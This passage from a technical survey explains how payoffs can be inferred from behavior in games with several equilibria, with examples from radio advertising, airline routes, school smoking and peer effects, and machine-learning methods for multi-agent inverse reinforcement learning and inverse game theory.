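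Sweeting also finds that the incentive is much stronger during drive time, when many people listen in their cars. This fits De Paula and Tang's tests, which detected several equilibria in the late afternoon but not at midday. But a weak incentive is also harder to measure. If d were 1.5 at midday, the simplified game would have one equilibrium, with stations split evenly, and the data would look the same as if stations ignored each other.

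As with de Paula and Tang's test, the main rival explanation is that local conditions, such as news schedules, make different time slots attractive in different cities. The stronger clustering in drive time doesn't rule this out, since traffic reports could also matter most then.

Sweeting's *Coordination, Differentiation and the Timing of Radio Commercials* (2006) provides separate evidence from the timing of commercials on 1,094 stations. In its model, how the amount of overlap changes with market characteristics, such as the number of stations, depends on whether stations want to coordinate or differ. The data consistently fit coordination. This evidence doesn't depend on markets being in different equilibria, although it could mislead if the number of stations were related to local conditions.

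### How much rival behavior has to vary

The two equilibria helped because they changed what each player's rival did without changing the player's own payoffs. Anything else that does this, such as a tax on the rival, would also help. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how much variation a researcher needs when today's actions affect tomorrow's conditions. In their model, a firm's payoff can depend on the state of the market, its own action and its rivals' actions. They assume that the discount factor and the distribution of private shocks are known, and that the firm's payoff function is the same in all the data.

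There are two kinds of variation, one in rival policies (how likely a rival is to take each action in each state) and one in transition laws (how the players' actions change the state).

The researcher needs a second transition law because potential-based shaping changes a player's payoffs without changing their behavior. The shaping terms cancel because they contain the expected value of the next state under one particular transition law. They no longer cancel under a different law, so the researcher can tell the true payoffs from the altered ones. Seeing more rival policies under the same law doesn't help, because the terms cancel whatever the rival does.

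Different transition laws, in turn, can't make up for too few rival policies. Suppose that a market is weak or strong, and that a firm receives the following payoffs whatever it does itself:

| Market | Rival absent | Rival present | Average under policy 1 | Average under policy 2 | Average under policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 (rival present 20%) | 0.6 (60%) | 0.8 (40%) |
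| Strong | 2 | 0 | 1.0 (rival present 50%) | 0.6 (70%) | 1.2 (40%) |

Under policies 1 and 2, the firm gets the same average payoff in both kinds of market, so it has no reason to make the market stronger, however its actions affect the market. A researcher who saw only these two policies couldn't distinguish this firm from one that the rival never hurts. Under policy 3, the strong market is worth 0.4 more, and the firm's choices would reflect the difference.

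In general, with M states and B combinations of rival actions, the researcher needs at least

(M × B − 1) / (M − 1)

rival policies, rounded up. For a single rival that is either in or out, this is always three. If payoffs can depend on rivals' actions in any way, the researcher also needs two transition laws. Liu and Lin prove that suitably chosen data with these minimum numbers are enough to recover the payoffs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behavior.

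The number of policies grows quickly with the number of rivals unless the researcher restricts how they affect payoffs. With five rivals and at least 32 states, the requirement is:

- 33 policies if any combination of rivals can have its own effect.
- 7 if each rival has its own effect and the effects add up.
- 3 if only the number of active rivals matters and each one has the same effect.

With either restriction, a single transition law can also be enough, although the researcher may then need more policies.

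### Identified but barely measured

Suppose the rival enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three different equilibria. These can meet the requirement on the number of equilibria, and a researcher with infinite data could then recover the payoffs exactly. But if the rival's presence lowers a firm's payoff by d, moving from the first equilibrium to the third changes the firm's expected payoff by only 0.002 × d. To estimate d to within 1, the researcher would have to measure that change to within 0.002.

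Liu and Lin prove that no choice of transition laws avoids this problem. If the rival's policies are all close together, making the differences between them ten times smaller means the researcher needs about 100 times as much data to measure a single rival's effect equally well.

For payoffs that depend on two rivals jointly, the factor is about 10,000. Because private shocks are independent, the two rivals' choices are independent, and a joint effect shows up in the data only to the extent that both rivals depart from their usual behavior. If each rival's probability of entry moves by 0.1, the part of the payoff that depends on the combination moves by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times the size of the joint effect.

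Liu and Lin simulated 2,000 markets with one rival. When the rival's entry probability varied by at most 20 percentage points around a common value, the 95% interval for a payoff difference involving the rival was about 0.3 wide. When it varied by at most 1 point, the interval was 8.8 wide. The interval for a difference that didn't involve the rival stayed at about 0.11. Their method for calculating these intervals remains valid when the data are barely informative. Conventional intervals can be too narrow because they don't account for errors in the estimated rival policies. In a simulation with two rivals, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value only about 75% of the time, even with 8,000 markets.

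Liu and Lin then asked what they could learn from American's decisions about Southwest's effect on American's payoffs. They used US flight records for 2016 to 2019 and kept the 241 routes on which both airlines appear, which gave 2,204 route-quarters. Southwest was active in 95.4% of those route-quarters. To find variation in its behavior, they divided the data into six groups by period and route length.

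Most of the apparent variation was noise. Each cell was a combination of group and market state, and half of the cells had eight observations or fewer. With eight observations, a single absence changes the estimated probability by 12.5 percentage points. In three of the five ways Liu and Lin divided the data, Southwest's behavior differed across groups no more than chance would produce.

In the main version, the data formally identified 42 of 48 payoff directions (combinations of payoffs that could be learned separately), including some that involve Southwest. For the most favorable of these, the 95% interval was 52.7 logit (log-odds) units wide. All of American's observed behavior spans only 8.9 units, the distance from a 1.2% chance of flying to a 98.8% chance. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much information. The data also didn't reject a model in which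 American ignores Southwest altogether.

Southwest may still affect American, but we can't measure that effect from these routes. Even the usable variation may be overstated, because the groups also differ in fuel prices and types of route, so American's payoffs may have differed between them.

### Regrouping agents

Researchers can't order Southwest off a route, but in some settings they can observe the same agents with different partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In their model, an agent's total reward is

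its own reward + λ × the average of its partners' own rewards

where λ is the agent's altruism. A selfish agent has λ = 0, and a spiteful one has a negative λ.

Suppose a chef can pass ingredients to a colleague, and the log-odds of passing them are λ × (the colleague's gain) − c, where c is how much the chef dislikes passing them. When the colleague gains 2, the chef passes them 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1. This chef could be an altruist who dislikes passing them (λ = 1, c = 1) or a selfish chef who enjoys it (λ = 0, c = −1). If the chef passes ingredients 38% of the time to a colleague who gains 0.5, the log-odds are −0.5, and only λ = 1 and c = 1 fit both observations.

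Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version for agents in a logit equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Every agent must appear in two groups, and its partners in the two groups must behave differently enough that no reshaping of its rewards would explain its behavior in both. The data then determine each agent's altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant. With one more agent than a group can hold, three groups may be enough. Changing an agent's partners can serve the same purpose as changing the transition law because the model assumes that an agent's own reward doesn't depend directly on what others do. This is a strong restriction of the kind Liu and Lin consider.

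Researchers tested the idea on three simulated chefs, all slightly antisocial, who work two at a time. They inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recorded episodes, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, using three pairs instead of one reduced the error in the inferred altruism from 0.076 to 0.008, and the error in the chefs' own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016.

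They then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with adjustable altruism. A competing method that used data from only one pair produced a partner that became no more useful to the chef as its altruism increased, and sometimes became less useful.

The model assumes that agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic toward everyone. If someone is kind to friends and cold to strangers, comparing groups would give the wrong answer. The proof also assumes that the partners' expected rewards vary with circumstances, since otherwise caring about them wouldn't affect behavior. Researchers usually can't verify that the groups differ enough, so Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend using several groups.

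They also assert that a set of rewards has only one logit equilibrium, but the Sunday-opening game, whose equations have the same form, has three. Their identification argument doesn't need this assertion because it uses only observed behavior. But any method that computes one equilibrium for candidate rewards may find a different one from the one the agents played.

### Checking the variation first

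A researcher can mostly judge whether several equilibria pin down payoffs before estimating any, because this depends on how rivals behaved, not on what anyone gained. Counting the distinct rival policies and transition laws shows whether the payoffs can be recovered in principle. If there are too few, the researcher has to restrict how rivals affect payoffs or settle for bounds on the payoffs.

Passing the count isn't enough, though. In Liu and Lin's finest division of the airline data, the median cell had no observations, yet 192 of 240 payoff directions still counted as identified. They therefore suggest estimating one common policy for the rival, using it to simulate new data with the same number of observations in each cell, and checking whether the real differences between groups are larger than the simulated ones, which arise by chance.

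Differences that pass this check may still come from the mix of markets. If Southwest always flies to holiday destinations and seldom to business centers, it will serve a larger share of markets in a group with more holiday routes, even if it behaves the same way on each kind of route in every group. American's payoffs may also differ between the two kinds of route. The researcher should therefore look for variation among markets of the same kind and count only those markets as the sample.

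Finally, the researcher can work out roughly how precise the estimate will be. Suppose a shop opens about half the time in each of two groups of 500 Sundays, so the difference in its log-odds has a standard error of about 0.13. Dividing this by the difference in the neighbor's opening rate gives the standard error of d. If the neighbor opens 20% of the time in one group and 80% in the other, the 95% interval for d is about ±0.4. If the neighbor opens 50% and 52% of the time, the interval is about ±12, and narrowing it to ±0.4 would take 900 times as many Sundays.

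## Inferring peer influence in large groups

To estimate how one shop behaves, a researcher needs data from many Sundays or many streets. In a school with 1,000 students, one day of data is enough to measure the share who smoke to within a few percentage points. If each student responds to that share and not to particular classmates, the researcher can learn what students were responding to from a single school. As de Paula explains, the average choice in a large group is a reliable estimate of what its members expected of one another. Different schools can then be in different equilibria without distorting the estimates. Unlike American and Southwest, students have no fixed roles, so the model gives them all the same payoff formula.

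### When several averages are possible

The standard model comes from Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*. Each person chooses 1 (to smoke, say) or −1 (not to). The average choice m runs from −1 if nobody smokes to 1 if everybody does, so m = 0.5 means that 75% smoke. A person's private leaning toward smoking is h, and J is the pull of others. With logistic private shocks, the log-odds of smoking are 2 × (h + J × m). If everyone has the same h, the average choice this produces is tanh(h + J × m), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. In equilibrium people's expectations are correct, so

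m = tanh(h + J × m)

Suppose h is 0 and J is 1.5. Then m = 0 is a solution, but so is m = 0.86, because 1.5 × 0.86 = 1.29 and tanh(1.29) = 0.86. By symmetry, so is m = −0.86. Students with identical preferences could therefore have a smoking rate of 93% or 7%. The solution at 0 is unstable. If students expect an average of 0.1, the actual average will be 0.15, and if they then expect 0.15, it will be 0.22, and so on up to 0.86.

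To find the threshold, compare the curve tanh(J × m) with the straight line m. The curve has slope J at m = 0 and gets flatter on either side. If J is at most 1, the curve stays below the line for every positive m, and 0 is the only solution. If J is above 1, the curve starts out above the line but can never exceed 1, so the two must cross again. (The threshold for the radio stations was 2 because their incentive was in units of log-odds.)

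A private leaning shifts the curve and can remove the extra equilibria. They disappear when the curve only touches the line, which happens where J × (1 − m²) = 1. For J = 1.5, this gives m = ±0.58 and h = ±0.21. At h = 0.21, 60% of the group would smoke if they ignored one another. If the leaning is stronger than 0.21 in either direction, the group has only one equilibrium.

### The reflection problem

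People in the same group often behave alike. To explain this, Manski (2006) contrasts endogenous effects, in which a person's behavior depends on how common that behavior is in the group, with correlated effects, in which people behave alike because they face similar environments. Economists add contextual effects, in which the other members' characteristics directly affect a person's behavior.

In a linear model, endogenous and contextual effects can be impossible to separate. Suppose that a student's weekly reading time is x + X hours, where x is the time their own parents read and X is the class average of x. One explanation is that classmates' parents matter directly, perhaps because they volunteer in the class library. Another is that each student reads x hours plus half of m, the class's average reading time. Then m = X + 0.5 × m, so m = 2X, and half of m is X. Both explanations predict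 the same reading time for every student in every class. But if a program directly added an hour to each student's reading, the average would rise by one hour under the first explanation and by two under the second.

Inferring peer influence from group behavior runs into the reflection problem, named for a mirror image that moves whenever the person does. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) shows that the effect of group behavior can't be recovered if the attributes that define the group and the attributes that directly affect behavior are functions of each other. It also can't be recovered if they are statistically independent, because then the groups don't differ in anything that would make their average behavior differ.

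Friendship data can solve the linear problem. If students respond to their friends instead of the whole class, a friend's friend who isn't my friend affects me only through our mutual friend. According to Blume, Brock and colleagues, who build on work by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, the linear model fails only when the network consists of separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone. Even then, differences in group size help if people respond to the average of the others in their group. But the researcher has to know the network, and who befriends whom must be unrelated to the unobserved influences on behavior.

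### Why a bounded average helps

Now suppose the researcher records only whether each student reads for pleasure. Let the private leaning h be d × y, where y is a measure of the class's background, and let both d and J be 0.5. Solving the equilibrium equation gives these shares:

| Background y | Share who read | Value of d needed if J were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.84 |
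| 2 | 95% | 0.72 |

A researcher who assumed no peer influence would need a different effect of background for each class. The class average can't exceed 1, however favorable the background y is, so it levels off as y rises. In the linear model, the average rises in exact proportion to y, so their effects can't be told apart.

The argument depends on the shape of the curve, because J = 0 with some other distribution of private shocks would also fit these three shares. Brock and Durlauf (2007), in *Identification of binary choice models with social interactions*, show that the researcher can estimate that distribution instead of assuming it. Everyone in a class has the same background y and the same average m, so comparing classmates with different individual characteristics reveals the distribution. Comparing classes then separates d from J. This method requires individual characteristics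 and class backgrounds to both vary widely, and private shocks to be independent of them and of one another.

Wide variation across classes in the share of students who read also matters in practice. If the share is between 40% and 60% in every class, the curve is so close to a straight line that the model is almost the same as the linear one.

### Influences the researcher can't see

Suppose two schools have J = 1.5 and no private leaning, and one has settled at an average of 0.86 and the other at −0.86. The same averages would arise with J = 0 if something unobserved gave the first school a leaning of 1.29 and the second −1.29. The unnoticed flea market created the same ambiguity for the Sunday shops. Since m is the same for everyone in a school, J × m can always be relabeled as a hidden influence specific to that school. We therefore can't learn anything about J from the data without some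 restriction on hidden influences.

Blume and colleagues describe several partial remedies proposed by Brock and Durlauf. If the hidden influence is constant over time, the researcher can follow the same groups and relate changes in their behavior to changes in observed conditions. This recovers J, but not the effects of background characteristics that never change.

A second remedy is to look for pattern reversals. With J = 1.5, a class with a leaning of 0.1 can settle at 95% or 10%, and one with a leaning of −0.1 can settle at 90% or 5%. Suppose most classes with the better background end up at 10% and most with the worse background end up at 90%. If hidden influences tend to be at least as favorable where the observed background is better, only multiple equilibria can explain this, so J must be large enough to produce them. A single pair of classes isn't enough, since their hidden influences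 could differ by chance. The assumption about hidden influences fails if, for example, disadvantaged schools get the best reading teachers.

Self-selection can produce a similar restriction. If more able students tend to end up with better teachers, classes with better teachers should have higher averages, so lower averages in those classes again imply multiple equilibria. The researcher must assume that students and teachers match in this way, but doesn't have to model how students chose their classes.

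A third sign of multiple equilibria is that groups with the same observed background cluster around two different averages. As Blume and colleagues state Brock and Durlauf's result, if the distribution of the hidden influence has one peak, the distribution of group averages has one peak without peer influence and several when there are several equilibria. But group averages can have two peaks even without peer influence (J = 0). If the hidden influence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the smoking rates of otherwise identical schools have peaks near 2% and 98%, because large influences in either direction push rates toward 0% or 100%. Plotting the log-odds of smoking instead removes these false peaks.

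These patterns can show that peer influence exists and is strong, but they don't measure it. Their absence is only weak evidence against strong peer influence, since all groups may be in the same equilibrium. De Paula and Tang's correlation test, which suits small groups with labeled players, has the same limits.

### Two estimators

*The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Bisin, Moro and Topa, 2011) compares two ways to estimate the model. The direct method is maximum likelihood over both payoffs and equilibria. For each candidate value of the payoffs, it computes every equilibrium of each group and keeps the one that makes that group's data most likely. It then chooses the payoffs with the highest likelihood.

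The two-step method, which Moro used in 2003 to study labor market discrimination, doesn't require a rule for selecting among equilibria. It works as it does for the Sunday shops, with each group's average choice replacing the neighbor's opening rate.

Bisin and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with J between 1 and 3. With 20 groups of 5,000 people, the direct method took about 100 times as long as the two-step method. In one design, the direct method's typical error in J was 0.18, compared with 0.03 for the two-step method. In another, the errors were 0.05 and 0.04. Because the direct method uses maximum likelihood, it should in principle be at least as precise, but its search sometimes got stuck near the wrong equilibrium.

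A third method estimates a selection rule together with the payoffs. In a test on 300 groups of 200 people, its typical error in J was 0.025 when the rule had the right form, against 0.080 for the two-step method, which relies on group averages that are noisier in small groups. When the rule wrongly excluded the middle equilibrium, the third method's error rose to 0.75, while the two-step method's stayed at 0.08.

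### Smoking in American high schools

Bisin and colleagues then applied the two-step method to the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), which surveyed American students in 1994–95 and asked them to name their friends. They used 45 high schools with at least 400 students each. When they estimated each school separately, they found that in every school students whose friends smoked were more likely to smoke, after allowing for characteristics such as age, grades and race. When they used the same parameters for all schools, they estimated the influence of friends at 0.83 and the influence of the school as a whole at 0.72.

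To compute equilibria, they used a simpler version of the model without friendships, in which the school's influence on students could vary between schools. Of the 41 schools they analyzed this way, 40 had several equilibria, and in 35 of those the actual smoking rate matched the middle one. In one school, for example, 18.7% of students smoked, and the model's equilibria were 0.2%, 18.4% and 100%. If every school had been in its lowest equilibrium, smoking would have been 14.3 percentage points lower on average.

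The prevalence of the middle equilibrium is a reason to doubt these estimates. For a school of identical students, the three equilibria in the example correspond to h ≈ 3.4 and J = 6.5. If smoking there rose from 18.4% to 20%, and students responded to the latest rate, the next rates would be about 25%, 59% and nearly 100%. It would be surprising if 35 schools were all at such unstable equilibria.

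The estimates also depend on the assumption that, apart from the effects of age and grades, every school has the same baseline inclination to smoke. The model attributes the remaining differences between schools to differences in J. But a smoking rate of 18.4% could also arise with J = 0 and a private leaning of −0.74. If the schools differ in some unobserved way, such as how easily students can buy cigarettes, the model will wrongly attribute that difference to peer influence.

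This affects the study's most surprising result, that smoking would be about 70 percentage points higher without peer influence. In the example school, h ≈ 3.4 implies that almost every student would smoke without peer influence, and that classmates who don't smoke discourage them. If h were −0.74 and J were 0, removing peer influence would not change the smoking rate.

### When people choose their peers

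The smoking study deliberately ignores the possibility that smokers choose other smokers as friends. An older study of best-friend pairs in the same survey, *Peer Effects and Multiple Equilibria in the Risky Behavior of Friends*, reduces this problem by starting with pairs in which neither friend had begun to smoke, use marijuana, play truant or have sex. It allows for unobserved differences between students and estimates peer effects in two ways, using simple rules for which equilibrium is chosen and using a method that leaves that choice open.

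*Social Interactions Models with Latent Structures* (2026) gives every group its own constant to account for whatever its members have in common, but takes the friendships as given. *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (2025) models which peers a person pays attention to and lets this depend on recent choices. The researcher must observe everyone's choices over a long period to recover the network and the preferences in this second model.

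*Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (Volpe, 2026) lets people conform to some members of their network and distinguish themselves from others. This can make multiple equilibria harder to detect. Suppose a school has two equal halves, and each student is drawn toward their own half with a pull of 1 and away from the other with a pull of 0.5. One half can then settle at 93% smoking and the other at 7%, or the reverse. The school's smoking rate is 50% either way, so a researcher could not tell from school averages alone that there was more than one equilibrium.

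Volpe compares how a person responds to different members of the same network. The comparison removes any unobserved influence that affects the person's choice regardless of which member they are responding to. However, it shows only how much more one peer matters than another, not how much peers matter overall. In data on Tennessee primary school classrooms and on the take-up of deworming treatment in Kenya, Volpe finds that people conform more strongly to peers who are similar to them. The comparison accounts for self-selection when people join a network because of something all its members share, but if similar people also share an unobserved reason for behaving alike, that reason can still look like stronger conformity.

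## Inferring rewards with machine learning

The studies of smoking and reading estimate a few numbers in a payoff formula that the researcher wrote down in advance. Machine-learning researchers often use more flexible reward functions, such as neural networks. They usually want to use the result, for example to train a program that imitates the players or plays well against them. They call the task multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning if the game moves through states, and inverse game theory if it doesn't. Usually many reward functions fit the observed behavior (together they are called the feasible reward set), and the game may have several equilibria under each one. The methods differ most in how they deal with those equilibria.

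### Two early methods

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) assume that players are in a correlated equilibrium, in which they can coordinate through a shared signal. For example, two drivers at a crossing can follow a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it while the other obeys. Each player's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as delay and damage, with unknown weights. Regret is the most a player could have gained by behaving differently. The method looks for behavior that would cause no more regret than the observed behavior, whatever the weights are.

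Many patterns of behavior usually satisfy the conditions, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p × ln(p), a measure of randomness that is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. If the conditions left open only which of two drivers goes first, the method would predict that each goes first half the time. Maximum entropy is therefore a selection rule, like the coin flip in the entry example. The method's main output is a prediction of behavior, not an estimate of payoffs.

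Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) studied succinct games, in which relatively few numbers determine all the payoffs. If 30 drivers each choose between two roads, the full payoff table has about 32 billion entries. If a driver's delay depends only on the road and on how many drivers take it, 60 numbers are enough. Given an observed correlated equilibrium, their algorithm quickly finds payoffs of the known form that explain it. It needs no rule for selecting among equilibria, because it only requires that nobody would gain by deviating from their observed behavior. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that the problem becomes NP-hard when the structure of the game is unknown, so no algorithm is likely to solve all large cases quickly.

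### Learning rewards by imitation

MA-GAIL (Song et al., 2018) trains neural networks against each other. Some networks control the players, and others learn to distinguish the resulting behavior from recorded behavior. A player's network earns a reward when its behavior is mistaken for recorded behavior. MA-GAIL assumes that the game has only one equilibrium. If there were several, the players' networks could settle on a different one from the people in the records. The method mainly produces policies, and its reward is more a training signal than a description of what the players want.

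Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) adapted this approach to recover a usable reward. They imagine that players take turns revising their actions, each responding with some noise to the others' latest actions. Every action always has some chance of being chosen, so the process can get from any outcome to any other and has a single long-run distribution, which they define as the equilibrium. This definition guarantees a unique equilibrium, although *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists uniqueness as a requirement of the method.

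The drawback of this guarantee is that the definition contains a selection rule. For the two shops that decide whether to open on Sunday, with payoffs of −3.5 for opening alone and 10.5 more if the neighbor opens, the logit equations have three solutions. Under Yu, Song and Ermon's process, both shops are open 97% of the time and both are closed 3% of the time, because the process moves between the two patterns and stays longer in the first.

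On a street in the low equilibrium, each shop opens on 4.7% of Sundays, independently of the other. If we fit a model in which shops respond to each other's actual decisions, we would therefore estimate an interaction effect of 0 instead of 10.5. Such a model suits players who can see and react to each other, but not shops that have to decide at the same moment.

### Starting from the observed equilibrium

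Fu and colleagues run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for one player at a time, treating the other players' observed behavior as part of the environment, so they don't need to compute equilibria. Like the econometricians' two-step estimators, the method works for games with several equilibria as long as the data come from one of them. If the single-player learning is accurate enough, the observed behavior is approximately an equilibrium under the learned rewards.

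*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) treats inferring payoffs as a contest. One side chooses payoff parameters, and the other looks for each player's most profitable deviation from the observed behavior under those parameters. The first side wins if no player can gain by deviating, which means that the observed behavior is a Nash equilibrium. If each player's gain from deviating is a convex function of the parameters, standard optimization methods solve the problem efficiently. Inferring payoffs from an equilibrium can be easier than finding an equilibrium from given payoffs, because no fast general method is known for the latter.

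When the researcher has only records of play, the method searches for parameters and an equilibrium that together reproduce those records, so the fit to the data determines which equilibrium it picks. This search is harder, and Goktas and colleagues can guarantee only that it reaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement.

Any parameters that explain the data count as a solution for the contest. *Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the incenter, the direction farthest from the limits set by the data. Suppose a firm cares about profit and sales, and its behavior under varying market conditions shows only that the weight on sales is between 0.18 and 2.75 times the weight on profit. If we draw the two weights as an arrow, with profit on the horizontal axis and sales on the vertical axis, the arrow can point anywhere between 10 and 70 degrees.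 The incenter is 40 degrees, where the weight on sales is 0.84 times the weight on profit.

The incenter can be at most 30 degrees off, while a choice at the edge could be 60 degrees off. Small errors in the data move the limits, but they are least likely to rule out the incenter. The data don't favor it over the other directions in the range, though, so reporting only the incenter hides how wide the range was. The method also handles players who are only close to equilibrium, by looking for the parameters that violate the equilibrium conditions least.

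### Reading payoffs from noisy choices

Many recent results assume that players are in a logit equilibrium, as the Sunday shops are. Machine-learning papers usually describe this as entropy regularization. Each player maximizes their expected payoff plus a bonus for randomness, which is λ times the entropy of their own strategy. The best strategy then gives each action a probability proportional to

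exp(expected payoff of the action / λ)

where λ is the noise level, or temperature. The shops' private shocks led to the same formula, so an observer can't tell a taste for randomness from hidden shocks. For any two actions a and b,

λ × ln(p(a) / p(b)) = expected payoff of a − expected payoff of b

The expectations are over the other players' strategies, which the observer can estimate by counting how often they play each action. If λ is known, each pair of actions gives an equation that is linear in the payoffs. The observer can then infer how much a player's expected payoffs differ between actions from that player's own probabilities, which give no information about the player's payoffs in an exact mixed equilibrium.

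In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work out what these equations identify in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations for m × n payoffs, too few to determine them all. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. The data identify the weights if and only if d of the equations are independent.

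Take a penalty kick. The kicker gains b by shooting left, the stronger side, and loses s if the goalkeeper dives the same way. With a noise level of 1, the equations are

kicker's log-odds of left = b + s × (1 − 2 × keeper's share of left)

keeper's log-odds of left = s × (2 × kicker's share of left − 1)

Suppose the kicker shoots left 60% of the time and the keeper dives left 70% of the time. The second equation gives s = 0.85 / 0.2 ≈ 4.2, and the first then gives b ≈ 2.1. An observer who ignored the keeper would estimate b at about 0.4.

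If both players chose left exactly half the time, the second equation would become 0 = s × 0. We would learn that b is 0 but nothing about s. When the equations don't determine some of the weights, as here, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights that converges to the feasible set as the data accumulate.

The equations use logarithms of frequencies, so rare actions matter a great deal. An action with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 rounds, in which case the logarithm of its observed frequency is undefined. Someone who chooses the better action 99.99% of the time appears to have a payoff gap 2.3 noise units larger than someone who does so 99.9% of the time. That inference depends entirely on the logit formula being accurate for very rare mistakes.

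In practice the observer doesn't know how noisy the players are. The penalty data then determine only b/λ and s/λ, since doubling all the payoffs and the noise leaves the players' behavior unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) normalizes the overall size of the rewards and estimates the weights and the noise level together. It gives conditions under which both are uniquely determined, and confidence sets for when they aren't. If we set s to 1 in the example, the noise level is 0.24 and b is 0.5.

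This works in the penalty example because the kicker and the keeper share one noise level. If the kicker made more mistakes than the keeper, the two equations would contain three unknowns even after the normalization.

| Method | What it observes | How it assumes people play | Which equilibrium it uses | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waugh and colleagues | Joint behavior | Correlated equilibrium | The most random behavior that qualifies | A prediction of behavior |
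| Kuleshov and Schrijvers | A correlated equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium of a game with known structure | The observed one | Payoffs that explain it |
| Song and colleagues | Records of states and actions | Nash equilibrium | Assumes there is only one | Policies and a training signal |
| Yu and colleagues | Records of states and actions | Noisy responses to others' latest actions | The only long-run distribution | A reward function and policies |
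| Fu and colleagues | Records of states and actions | Nash equilibrium | The observed one | A reward function for each player |
| Goktas and colleagues | Strategies or records of play | Nash equilibrium | The observed one, or one that reproduces the records | Payoff parameters, and policies if it has only records |
| Cui and colleagues | Equilibria under varying conditions | Exact or approximate Nash equilibrium | The observed ones | The parameters farthest from the limits |
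| Liao and colleagues | Actions in zero-sum games | Logit equilibrium, known noise | There is only one | Payoffs or a set of payoffs |
| *Blind Inverse Game Theory* | Actions in zero-sum games | Logit equilibrium, unknown noise | There is only one | Normalized payoffs and the noise level |

### Does noise make the equilibrium unique?

Entropy regularization leaves every zero-sum game with exactly one equilibrium, though some papers justify it by claiming this for all games. In a penalty kick, the kicker shoots left less often as the keeper dives left more often, while the keeper dives left more often as the kicker shoots left more often. If we draw these two responses as curves, one falls and the other rises, so they cross exactly once. In larger zero-sum games, the equilibrium is unique because the entropy bonuses make the objective strictly concave in one player's probabilities and strictly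 convex in the other's. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* both study only zero-sum games, so they can rely on uniqueness.

The equilibrium isn't always unique. Each Sunday shop is more likely to open if it expects the other to open, so both shops' response curves rise, and they cross at three equilibria. Enough noise removes the extra equilibria. A shop's probability of opening can rise by at most d/4 for each unit increase in the other shop's probability, where d is the interaction effect in units of the noise. If d is below 4, the curves can cross only once. The shops' d is 10.5, so making the noise more than 2.6 times as large would guarantee a single equilibrium.

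Freihaut and Ramponi claim that the equilibrium is unique in games that needn't be zero-sum. They illustrate this with a stag hunt in which each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. The game has only one equilibrium at the noise levels they chose, but it has three when both hunters have a noise level of 0.25. In these, each hunter hunts stag 2.8%, 13% or nearly 100% of the time. The extra equilibria disappear only at noise levels above about 0.28.

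Freihaut and Ramponi's description of which rewards fit a logit equilibrium doesn't require the equilibrium to be unique, and neither does Villin and Dimitrakakis's argument about regrouped agents. But a program trained on a correctly inferred reward could still settle in an equilibrium that nobody observed, which is the problem regularization was meant to solve.

Freihaut and Ramponi also use the example to show that regularization excludes misleading rewards, such as those that make hunting the stag the best choice whatever the partner does. That result comes from two further assumptions, that the hunters have the same payoffs and that one is noisier than the other. The hunters then behave differently, which gives two different equations for the two unknown payoff gaps. If they were equally noisy, they would behave alike, and the two equations would be the same. With a noise level of 1,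 for example, each would hunt the stag 94% of the time. They would also do so if the stag were better by 2.87 when the partner hunts stags and by 1 when the partner hunts hares.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, need only the weaker fact that, in every game, a player with an entropy bonus has exactly one best response to any given strategy of the others. In their setting, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it, so the follower never has to guess which equilibrium the leader intends.

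### Testing rewards in new situations

Imitating the recorded behavior well is weak evidence that a learned reward is right, because every feasible reward explains that behavior. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, and both lose heavily if neither swerves. They gave their method demonstrations of the equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight.

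The learned rewards reproduced this behavior exactly. But they made swerving the best choice for driver 1 and going straight the best choice for driver 2, whatever the other did. Driver 1 would swerve even if driver 2 were about to swerve too, and the equilibrium with the roles reversed disappeared. Fu and colleagues had restricted each driver's reward to depend only on that driver's own action, which amounts to estimating the payoffs against the one opponent in the data.

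They then tested the inferred rewards against new opponents in a simulated auction with four bidders, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The program first inferred bidder 1's reward from bids. The researchers then lowered the item's average value to the other three bidders by 1, so that bidder 1 faced weaker competition and had to bid differently. The table shows bidder 1's average payoff.

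| How bidder 1 chooses bids | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copies the earlier strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Uses a reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Uses a learned value for the item, with known auction rules | 0.252 | 0.458 |

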